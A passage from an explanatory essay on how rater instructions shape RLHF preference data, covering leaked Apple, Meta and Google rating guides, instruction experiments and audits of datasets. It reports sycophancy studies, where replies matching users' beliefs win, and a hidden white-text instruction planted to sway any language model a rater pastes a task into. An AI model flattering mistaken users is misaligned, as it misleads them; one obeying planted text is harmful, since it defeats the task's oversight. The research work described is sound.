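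Apple built part of its order of priority into the rating software, which won't accept the top satisfaction score for an answer that is wordy, badly written, slightly harmful or less than fully truthful. Answer B about the tomato plants lists eight causes and gets one wrong, so it would probably count as "partially truthful" and be barred from the top score, however useful the rater found the other seven. OpenAI's exception for low-stakes tasks would have let the same rater rank B first, a discretion that Apple's software removes, at least from the satisfaction score.

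Raters regain some discretion when they compare answers. Search Engine Land reports that truthful and safe answers should always rank above misleading or harmful ones, but that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. Raters can follow both instructions when the warmer answer is also true. If it is slightly wrong, they have to decide how much inaccuracy makes an answer misleading.

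Two of Apple's harm categories cover matters that were hard to find in the published guides. Psychological danger includes emotional manipulation and "illusory reliance", which seems to mean a user's misplaced dependence on the assistant. Misconduct includes plagiarism, so a rater might mark down a finished essay written for a student. How often raters apply either category is unknown.

The last category is anything related to Apple's brand, including its products, people and company news. Apple added this attribute, which matters mainly to the company. A model trained on these ratings could learn to avoid fair questions about Apple, and a user might never find out why. Apple did not respond to Search Engine Land's request for comment.

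9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes Politico's comparison of two Apple rating documents, one used from 2024 to early 2025 and one issued in March 2025. According to Politico, the March document removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Taiwan and other subjects to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. Politico linked the changes to the election of President Trump.

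Apple called it "completely false" that its approach or policy had shifted, and said it regularly updates the topics it uses for evaluation. Transperfect, which employs about 200 of the raters in Barcelona, also denied the report and said that none of the more than 70 updates it had received in a year had changed any policy. Neither company disputed the particular edits. With more than one update a week on average, a dataset collected over a few months could mix choices made under a dozen versions of the guide. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company revised its guide to serve people better or to avoid controversy.

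### Meta's line between acceptable and unacceptable

Apple's guide ranks answers from better to worse, while *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a Meta document that Reuters obtained in 2025, sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable (Global News carried the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document runs to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it. It defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots, though under it, acceptable answers aren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, who reported the story, said that Meta was using the document to train its model. He described acceptable answers as ones that might be unfortunate but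 that Meta wouldn't adjust the model to prevent.

A line like this can work like the floors in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. If training rewards something else, such as keeping users talking, and restraint gets in the way, optimization should reduce restraint until it reaches the line, so the chatbot's behavior depends on where the company draws it. Meta's standards allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not descriptions of a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Horwitz told Hendrix that flirting was "fully baked in" to Meta's digital companions. What Meta rewarded among acceptable answers isn't public, so the link between the line and the flirting is a plausible guess.

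Several rules depend on wording that a rater can check quickly. The standards barred definitive legal, medical or financial advice in language such as "I recommend", and permitted false stories about real people if the chatbot said the stories were untrue. OpenAI had similarly replaced a question about potential harm with questions about features of the text. Such rules are easy to apply consistently, but a chatbot could push a patient towards a treatment just as firmly without saying "I recommend".

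Exceptions can also reverse a rule. Meta's standards prohibited hate speech but let the chatbot demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people counted as acceptable. Someone who saw only the headings would have thought Meta's raters penalized hate speech. News reports often give little more than headings, so the Project Lily and Copilot lists may omit similar exceptions.

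Meta's standards addressed the interests of people in pictures, at least famous ones. The company's image generator had to refuse requests for Taylor Swift naked or with exaggerated breasts. If a user asked for Swift topless and covering her breasts with her hands, the generator could instead show her holding an enormous fish. Microsoft could have a comparable policy outside the Copilot rating guide, since companies may cover the attributes they care about in several documents.

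Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, which makes it the best verified of these leaks. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

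### Google's raters and the questions they can't judge

Google's rating guides include accuracy as a criterion, but reporters have repeatedly found raters who couldn't assess it. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes a 2023 Bloomberg report on Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. In some cases, the guidelines instructed raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

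Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* covers a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Google had changed its instructions to raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were supposed to skip tasks that required critical expertise they lacked, in coding or mathematics for example. Under the new ones, they could not skip prompts because they needed specialized knowledge, and had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. One rater asked whether the point of skipping hadn't been to pass the task to someone better.

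Letting raters skip what they don't understand leaves gaps in the data on hard questions, as it did for InstructGPT. Asking them to rate only the parts they understand fills those gaps, but mostly with judgements of layout and style. A developer who ignores the rater's note will mistake these for judgements of the whole answer. Google told Engadget that it values feedback on style and format as well as content. It added that it had asked raters to rate only what they understood, so accuracy shouldn't necessarily change.

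The problem persisted when The Guardian reported on Gemini's raters in 2025. According to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, raters without special expertise were checking answers on astrophysics, architecture and medicine, under tight deadlines and with fast-changing guidelines. One described pressure to work faster while rating material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Tight deadlines matter here because a dosing error takes longer to find than a clumsy sentence. This is an example of the theory's case in which the instructions name an attribute that raters can't judge.

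Google says in its defence that these ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and only help it measure how well its systems work. If so, they are never used to train a reward model, and the worry about optimization is much weaker. The ratings could still influence the product indirectly if Google uses them to decide which version to release, but choosing among a few finished models optimizes for a flawed measure far less than training a model on it for thousands of steps.

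### Who writes the guides and how far raters follow them

Studies of data work give little reason to expect raters to correct a poor list by challenging it, though in principle they could. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies where workers label images. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to the workers' own views. They found instead that the interests and priorities of people higher up shaped the work, that workers received arbitrary categories from above, and that most people involved treated this as normal.

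*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Miceli and Posada, drew on 210 instruction documents, 55 interviews with workers, managers and the clients who request data, and direct observation. It found that the clients' view of the world enters the data through the instructions. Workers who depend on insecure jobs tend to obey the instructions, and interfaces and performance metrics further limit their choices. Apple's software, which blocks certain scores, is one such interface.

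These findings weaken the hope that raters will apply norms the guide leaves out. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's human mover, a rater may expect more trouble for departing from the guide than for following it to a bad result. But much of this research concerns data labelling in general, and labelling an object in a photograph leaves less room for taste than choosing between two essays. The Copilot raters complained and asked for a new flag, but they couldn't change the task themselves.

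Raters can ignore a guide they can't change. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had rated answers for various AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this mattered much because hundreds of others were also rating.

The reward model's loss function makes it possible to check. Suppose careful raters alone would produce a certain gap between the scores of two kinds of answer, and one choice in ten comes from somebody who isn't following the guide:

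| Gap from careful raters alone | Gap if 10% choose at random | Gap if 10% always pick the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.83 |

The contractor is partly right, because the better answer still scores higher in every case. But the gaps between scores shrink, and large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. A serious fault that nearly every careful rater would reject therefore gets a milder penalty than it deserves. This calculation is based on careless choices being spread evenly across tasks. If they are concentrated in long or technical answers, the gaps will shrink more for those answers.

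If raters hand the work to a language model, its choices, unlike random ones, may consistently favor certain kinds of answer, and the reward model will learn those preferences as if they were human. Contractors told Cox that OpenAI projects forbid AI use and that firms had dismissed people for it. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employs some of these raters, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

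Raters who use AI are difficult to catch. In an internal document, OpenAI tells the people who review raters' work not to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern. Signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Academic teams have the same problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes having raters choose between AI-generated research plans. After catching one rater using a language model in a pilot, the researchers added instructions in invisible white text that would affect a model's output if a rater pasted the whole task into it. A rater who retyped the question, let a model choose and wrote the critique personally would avoid this trap and leave few of the signs that OpenAI's reviewers look for.

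## Experiments that change the instructions and compare the labels

Published and leaked guides show what companies asked of raters, but not how the ratings would have differed under other instructions. To find out, researchers give the same items to separate groups of raters and change only the instructions. Most of these experiments come from related work, such as detecting hate speech or labelling photographs, where raters judge one item at a time instead of comparing two answers.

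### Asking for features or for a verdict

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking raters whether something has a feature that a rule bans gives different results from asking whether it breaks the rule, though the two methods ought to agree. If an apartment building bans large dogs, for example, a developer could ask raters whether each dog is large and let a computer apply the ban, or show raters the ban and ask whether each dog breaks it.

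The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog code and guidelines for an online forum. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content or obscene language. For each set, 20 crowdworkers per condition judged 2,000 pictures or comments. One group marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater marked any of the three. The other group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

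Raters asked about individual features produced more violations than raters asked for a verdict in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Some of the gap could come from errors adding up across features, because a rater who wrongly marks each of three features 5% of the time will produce a false violation 14% of the time. But the group giving verdicts also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the feature group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office, didn't close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody, and worry less about misdescribing a picture.

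They then trained classifiers on both sets of labels and tested them against verdicts on new items. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

Both groups used the same three attributes, so a list of attributes doesn't determine the labels. OpenAI made a similar switch for InstructGPT, from asking raters about potential harm to asking about features of the text. It is less clear how far the result applies to preference data. The reward model learns only from which answer in a pair won, so if a new question made raters equally harsh on both, the effect would cancel out. But the effect here was uneven. The two questions produced significantly different labels for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features raters disagreed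 on most.

### Rules, standards and a missing handrail

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving too fast. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested both as rater instructions in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They randomly divided 307 people from an online labor platform into groups and had everyone label the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users.

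The standard said only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. The full rules required a step-free entrance, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required any ramp to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. A third version, the incomplete rules, left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail. About half of the raters could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

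Raters were 85.6% accurate with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. Overall, the bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, although raters who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. When each group was analyzed separately, the bonus had a statistically significant effect only under the full rules, where accuracy reached 86.7%, so extra care probably helps most when raters know what to look for.

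Laux and colleagues made the answer key by applying the full rules, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those rules. Some wheelchair users could manage a ramp without a handrail, and a rater who thought so would have been marked wrong. Laux and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they took the rules from German building codes, and that differing interpretations aren't desirable in this field.

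The same feature makes the study useful for understanding omissions. Raters with incomplete rules didn't supply the missing requirements, and did only about two points better than raters with no detailed rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's human mover avoids the vase because nearly everybody knows not to break things, but few people know what a building code says about handrails. Raters can fill gaps in a guide with norms they already share, but they are unlikely to fill in specialist requirements. Questions about a photograph of an entrance also have something close to a right answer, which many comparisons of chatbot replies lack.

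### Examples that raters copy

Raters also learn from the worked examples in guides. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked at 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the items after reading instructions that included samples. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common wording in the samples and searched for it in the workers' items.

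On average, the dominant wording appeared in 73% of the samples and 61% of the collected items. In one set of questions about how long events last, every sample used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" would have worked too. Giving workers more samples didn't reliably help. In several datasets with relatively many samples, workers used the dominant wording even more often than the samples did.

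Some wordings come naturally to a task, so these figures alone don't prove that the workers were copying. For two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues therefore compared items collected with and without samples, and the wording was much rarer without them. They also trained smaller models only on items with the dominant wording, and these models scored about a quarter lower on other items.

In preference data, this applies most directly to the prompts. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote their own, and a few vivid examples in a guide could have concentrated those prompts on a few kinds of harm. Examples may also affect how raters judge responses, such as the one in HelpSteer2's guide where a bare "No" gets a higher mark than a correct full sentence. That is a guess, because Parmar and colleagues studied only what people write.

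### Inviting raters' views or enforcing one view

Both Laux's standard and Anthropic's undefined "harmful" leave raters to decide what the words cover. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that designers should choose deliberately between two approaches. In the descriptive approach, the designer encourages raters to express their own beliefs in order to learn what those beliefs are. In the prescriptive approach, the designer writes one belief into the guide and asks every rater to apply it.

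To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 British crowdworkers to three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | How often two raters agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

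Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the top row, raters used one label much more than the other, so they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. They agreed 74% of the time, which is only about 7 of the 33 points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.20.

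A short definition produced no more agreement among raters than asking for their personal opinions, and only the detailed guidelines increased it. The researchers had chosen posts that earlier raters disagreed about, so raters would disagree less over ordinary posts, but the comparison between groups is fair because everyone labelled the same posts. As with the photographs, raters gave yes-or-no labels to single items, and the researchers didn't train a model on the labels.

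Each approach has drawbacks. To represent a population's views, a designer may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item, while preference data often has one to three. The designer also can't easily tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, and merging everyone's answers into one label discards the minority views the designer wanted to collect. To enforce one view, somebody has to choose it, write a detailed guide to it and train raters to apply it. Raters still decide for themselves whatever the guide doesn't cover. But the model behaves more consistently, and if the guide is public, outsiders can read it and object to the view it enforces.

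Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against failing to choose between surveying raters' opinions and having raters apply one policy, because the resulting data is neither a proper survey nor the product of a single policy. Anthropic's 2022 project fits that description fairly well, since it left "harmful" undefined and collected a single score for each reply.

### Why agreement rose in HelpSteer2

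HelpSteer2's designers wanted raters to agree, and they tracked their progress with a version of kappa suited to scores from 0 to 4. It penalizes disagreement by the square of the distance, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. Wang and colleagues report these figures:

| Stage of the project | Kappa for helpfulness | Kappa for correctness | Kappa for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
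| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| Improved guidance and process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| Final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

The improvements included clearer guidance on borderline cases, such as whether an answer must fit the earlier turns of a conversation to count as coherent, and how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. But the vendor and the researchers also changed how they collected and checked ratings. When the first three raters were more than two points apart on helpfulness, they brought in two more and kept the three ratings that agreed best. They also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and had people review every rating at least twice.

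These steps can raise kappa even if no rater judges differently. Suppose three raters give an answer 0, 1 and 3, and two more give it 3 and 4. Keeping the closest three scores leaves 3, 3 and 4, which removes most of the disagreement from the data. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so if every answer had either three or five, about a fifth of the answers went through this process. The last rise in kappa, from 0.706 to 0.791, came from dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which raters were still far apart.

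The guidance probably helped. Agreement on coherence, one of the points the team had clarified, more than doubled, even though answers got extra raters based on disagreement about helpfulness. But this is a before-and-after comparison with many changes at once. Raters also gained practice, and later batches may have been easier. An experiment would have given the clarified guide to a random half of the raters, shown both halves the same answers and filtered both sets of ratings in the same way. The difference between the halves would measure the guidance's effect.

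### From the instructions to the trained model

The most direct test of how instructions affect a reward model would randomly assign human raters to different written instructions, have them compare the same answers from a language model, and train a reward model on each group's choices. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but several studies do part of it.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of human raters so they could repeat the ratings under different instructions. The model scored four answers to each user request under six different prompts. The researchers turned each set of scores into the same number of preference pairs and trained a smaller model on them with direct preference optimization.

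| Instructions to the model acting as rater | Trained model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (model before preference training) | 34.0 |
| Score one answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.5 |
| Score two answers together, no guidelines | 41.5 |
| Two together, general guidelines | 41.3 |
| Two together, with an explanation | 41.8 |
| Two together, general guidelines and an explanation | 41.2 |
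| Two together, detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.3 |

Detailed guidelines scored 0.9 points lower than general ones, and the simplest prompt did best. He and colleagues think the checklists narrowed what the rater considered, which would fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if the checklists left out things that matter.

The evidence for that is thin. The six prompts differ in more than their level of detail, and the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst includes any effect of switching from scoring one answer to scoring two. Even the worst prompt led to a gain of more than six points over no preference training. A language model wrote the detailed guidelines, so they may have been poor. Several of the benchmarks also use a language model as judge, which may favor the same kinds of answers as a model rating without guidelines. And a model rating without guidelines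 is still influenced by its developer's earlier training.

The closest experiment with human raters is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models from the company Skywork AI. The same raters checked preference pairs under three arrangements. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, the attributes to look for and how to judge them. In the third, they followed a full protocol and could consult search engines and advanced language models. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels from each arrangement.

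The initial reward model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. It reached 71.4 with unaided ratings, 72.1 with the notes and 74.2 with the full protocol. The model scored 0.7 points higher with the notes than with unaided ratings, but raters checked different pairs under each arrangement, and reward models trained on the three batches had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The notes may therefore have had almost no effect. The further 2.1-point gain with the full protocol is harder to attribute to the choice of pairs. It fits the theory's case where raters know they should judge accuracy but can't check it. However, raters could consult language models, so some of the gain may come from those models' opinions.

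In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different instructions and trained a reward function on each group's choices, but the task was a simple computer game. In the game, a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Raters learned this scoring and then compared short clips of play.

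The researchers taught one group to prefer the clip with the higher running total and another to prefer the clip with the better decisions. For example, if one vehicle picks up two coins on a long detour while another drives straight towards the goal, and neither arrives before the clip ends, the first has the higher total but the second has played better. A control group received no such training. Each group had ten people, and all three judged the same pairs of clips.

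Both trained groups followed their criterion significantly more closely than the control group did. Training raters to judge clips by good decisions led more often to a reward function that produced near-perfect play. Training them to judge clips by running totals gave comparatively poor results, even though they followed that criterion. This may be because a short clip's total leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. Everyone knew the same scoring rules, so the instructions changed the learned reward without changing anyone's idea of a good outcome.

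Smaller interventions had less effect, and rewording only the question made a significant difference in some settings but not others. When people learned a criterion in one game and were asked to apply it in another, the running total carried over but the judgement of decisions didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the people judging decisions reported more trouble concentrating. Fatigue could also limit what a 170-page guide achieves. For a language model that writes one answer at a time, the two criteria largely coincide, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their method to matter more for tasks with many steps.

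### What higher agreement can hide

Raters may agree more because they have stopped reporting what the guide leaves out, although developers often treat agreement as a sign of good data. Suppose two answers about the tomato plants are equally accurate, but one is warmer and a sentence longer. If 70% of raters choose the warmer answer when no rule covers such cases, two raters agree 58% of the time, and the reward model learns to score that answer about 0.85 higher. If the developer adds a rule that the shorter of two equally accurate answers wins, every careful rater picks the colder one. Agreement rises to 100%, and the reward model learns to score the colder answer higher.

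Röttger's prescriptive prompt openly asked raters to disregard whether they personally found a post hateful. The kappa of 0.78 therefore shows that the guidelines worked, but it doesn't measure whether they covered everything hateful. Röttger and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of quality only when the designer wants one view applied. When raters are supposed to give their own opinions, low agreement may accurately reflect how much those opinions differ.

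Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why disagreement is hard to interpret. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can be consistent, so testing raters twice on the same item won't reveal the difference. A guide that defines "helpful" as informative would raise agreement and remove emotional support from the data.

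Some disagreement is noise, because people give answers even when they have no real opinion. But removing unreliable raters also changes the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the raters who were least consistent with themselves, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that the inconsistency skews ratings in one direction and so doesn't average out. A developer who filters raters therefore needs to know what the discarded ratings had in common.

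Asking raters what the guide omits is an easy way to check it. In *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge whether replies were relevant, useful and informative. They then asked whether those three qualities covered the workers' own idea of a helpful reply, and promised a bonus for new ones. About 94% of responses added no new qualities. This is some evidence that the three were enough for short, practical conversations like those tested. But the workers had just spent their time applying the three qualities, which makes others harder to think of, and they could name only qualities that raters notice.

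Better benchmark scores can't settle the matter either, because an attribute missing from both the guide and the benchmark doesn't affect the score. A developer would have to measure the attribute directly. In the tomato example, that means giving two groups of raters different guides and counting how often each group prefers the warmer of two otherwise equal answers. If that share falls from 70% to zero as agreement rises, the guide has removed warmth from the data.

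## Audits: what preference data and reward models reward in practice

Few outsiders can hire two groups of raters and give them different guides, but anyone can download published preference data and audit it. An audit looks for attributes that are more common in winning answers than in losing ones.

### Checking choices against written principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, started from a written list and measured how often it could have settled a rater's choice. The list had 21 short principles from a project called Collective Constitutional AI, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For every pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or that neither did. Each pair then belonged to one of three groups:

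- In a consensus, one answer does better on at least one principle and the other does better on none. Suppose the principles are to be helpful, avoid harm and refer people to experts, and a user needs the emergency number. "911" is more helpful than "You should call the emergency telephone number", and the vaguer reply has no advantage on the other two.
- In a conflict, each answer does better on at least one principle. "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to someone who feels unwell, but "See a doctor" refers them to an expert.
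- In a case of indifference, neither answer does better on any principle. Two tomato answers with the same sound advice, one of them with a warmer opening, would be such a case.

In a consensus, the principles favor the same response, so the rater has nothing to decide. In a conflict, the rater decides which principle takes priority. In a case of indifference, the principles favor neither response, so the choice depends on something outside the list of principles.

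The team applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset whose raters also judged helpfulness and safety separately. In both, 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Where there was a consensus, Anthropic's raters went against it 28.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14.4% for raters' overall preferences, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness.

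Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong. Anthropic's raters never saw the 21 principles, and a rater might reject a reply for a fault that none of them covers. An almost empty reply can also do well on some principles. In one example, a user wanted to find a rich man through online dating, and a reply that only suggested "a different use of your time" got credit for avoiding professional advice. If the two replies had differed on no other principle, choosing the fuller one would have counted as arbitrary.

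The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, because the consensus came from its own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it 9.3% of the time on Anthropic's data, and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. The raters went against it 28.9% of the time, and some of that is likely disagreement with GPT-4o rather than carelessness.

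Conflicts between principles are more informative, because they show which principles raters put first. Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters sided with each principle against each of the others. They then fitted a weight for each principle, using the formula that reward models use for answers, so that principles with higher weights win more often. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, no principle won every time. The principles with the highest weights were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had some of the lowest weights. The low weight on helpfulness fits the earlier finding that a reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons tends to score less helpful answers higher.

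Reward models that the team trained on Anthropic's comparisons learned much the same order of principles, with roughly 14% to 21% of pairs reversed. They went against the consensus about 22% of the time, less often than raters did, perhaps because training averages out individual mistakes. But when the team used these reward models to train two language models, the language models' order stayed about as far from the raters' as before. The team measured this by asking each model which of two answers was better. Training rewards a model for the answers it writes, so those may have changed even though its judgments hadn't.

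Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a principle can't settle a case until someone decides which facts matter, how broadly the principle applies and how much it weighs against others. Whether a mild headache calls for an expert, for example, is a judgement. On this view, a pair can be a consensus for one reader and a conflict for another, so even the three groups depend on interpretation. Razeghi adds that some of these decisions are made outside the list, in rater instructions, tie-breaking rules and ways of combining votes, and that nobody can recover them from the final choices. This is a reason to be careful with the exact percentages, but it supports Buyl and colleagues' main point that a list of principles leaves a lot for someone else to decide.

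### The reasons raters give

Developers can also ask raters why they chose an answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released comparisons that raters had made alongside Nvidia's HelpSteer2 scores, with written reasons averaging about four sentences. The guide for these comparisons put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. It told raters to penalize needless length and to pick the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. It also told them to prefer a reply that expressed uncertainty if a question had no definite answer, an instruction that most of the published guides don't mention.

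The team had a language model read 6,618 of the reasons and answer yes or no to whether each one discussed a given factor.

| What the reason discusses | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Qualities close to the guide, such as being informative, truthful, well written or concise | 90.1% |
| Style, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Match with the user's views or way of writing | 1.4% |

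Most of the last row is about matching the user's writing style. Only 0.3% of reasons were about agreement with the user's stated views. Wang and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the guidance kept raters focused on substance.

The sample makes raters' reasons look more uniform than they were. The team removed comparisons on which raters were far apart or evenly balanced, then used one reason per comparison, always from a rater whose choice matched the overall result. This made unusual reasons less likely to be included. Raters also wrote their reasons just after scoring both answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes, so the attribute names would have been fresh in their minds.

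### Agreement with the user

Anthropic's helpfulness data gives a different impression. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ignored stated reasons and looked for attributes that predict which reply won. They had a language model label each pair of replies on 23 attributes, then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. In a regression of this type,

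P(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃)

where each *x* is 1 if reply A has more of the attribute, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each β measures how much an attribute counts when the others are the same. A β of 0.2 would mean that the reply with more of the attribute wins 55% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though which one came first depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

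So agreement with the user influences choices in one dataset but is rarely given as a reason for them in another. Rater instructions may explain part of the difference. The HelpSteer2-Preference guide ranks correctness second and tells raters to prefer a reply that corrects a false premise, while Anthropic mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to its raters' intuitions. HelpSteer2's raters, like Project Lily's, also judged replies to other people's prompts, so the flattery was aimed at someone else, whereas Anthropic's raters were flattered directly.

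But raters' stated reasons could also miss what influences their choices. A rater who likes a reply because it confirms their opinion will probably call it accurate, and the language model would then classify the reason as correctness. Psychologists have long found that people describe their own reasoning poorly. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two studies used different methods as well as different data. Running Sharma and colleagues' regression on Nvidia's comparisons would show this. If agreement still predicted the choices there, the stated reasons would be missing its influence.

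Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a reason and then a verdict, and it scored 88.1 on a benchmark for reward models. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained to give only the verdict. They suggest that a model may learn more from the choices than from the explanations about why answers win. This is weak evidence, because the dataset was small and writing an explanation is a harder task.

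The effect of agreement itself may be smaller than the first study implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The effect also varied with the subject and how the developer collected the ratings. A regression that counts every match with the user's beliefs does not distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one. Much of the effect in Anthropic's data may therefore come from rewarding agreement with correct users, which does no harm, though raters would still be teaching flattery wherever they reward agreement with mistaken ones.

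### Recovering attributes without a list

Buyl et al. and Sharma et al. both chose their attributes in advance, so they couldn't find attributes they hadn't thought of. The same applies to Obi et al.'s *Value Imprint* (2024), which, according to Buyl et al., audits preference datasets with a taxonomy of human values.

Other researchers derive the attributes from the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses Anthropic's method of training from written principles. It uses a language model to propose principles that would explain a set of choices, then tests how well AI raters reproduce those choices by applying the principles. The result is a short guide that the original raters might have been following, whatever their real instructions were.

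Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, avoid asking a language model to guess the principles. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild this difference from a few active units. It has 32 units, of which about four are active for each pair, so each unit tends to represent one recurring difference between answers.
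2. A language model reads five pairs in which a unit is strongly active and describes the difference in words. A second model labels 300 other pairs using only that description. The researchers keep the unit only if the labels match its activity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each difference changes an answer's chance of winning when the answers are the same length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets and scored how well each method predicted raters' choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recovered attributes averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, so they account for roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

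One dataset included raters' written reasons, which the method never used. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the four attributes active for that pair, compared with 33% for four attributes picked at random. The reasons seem informative, but many don't match anything the method found for that pair.

Some of the attributes are surprising. PRISM and Community Alignment, in the table below, contain conversations about people's values. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models.

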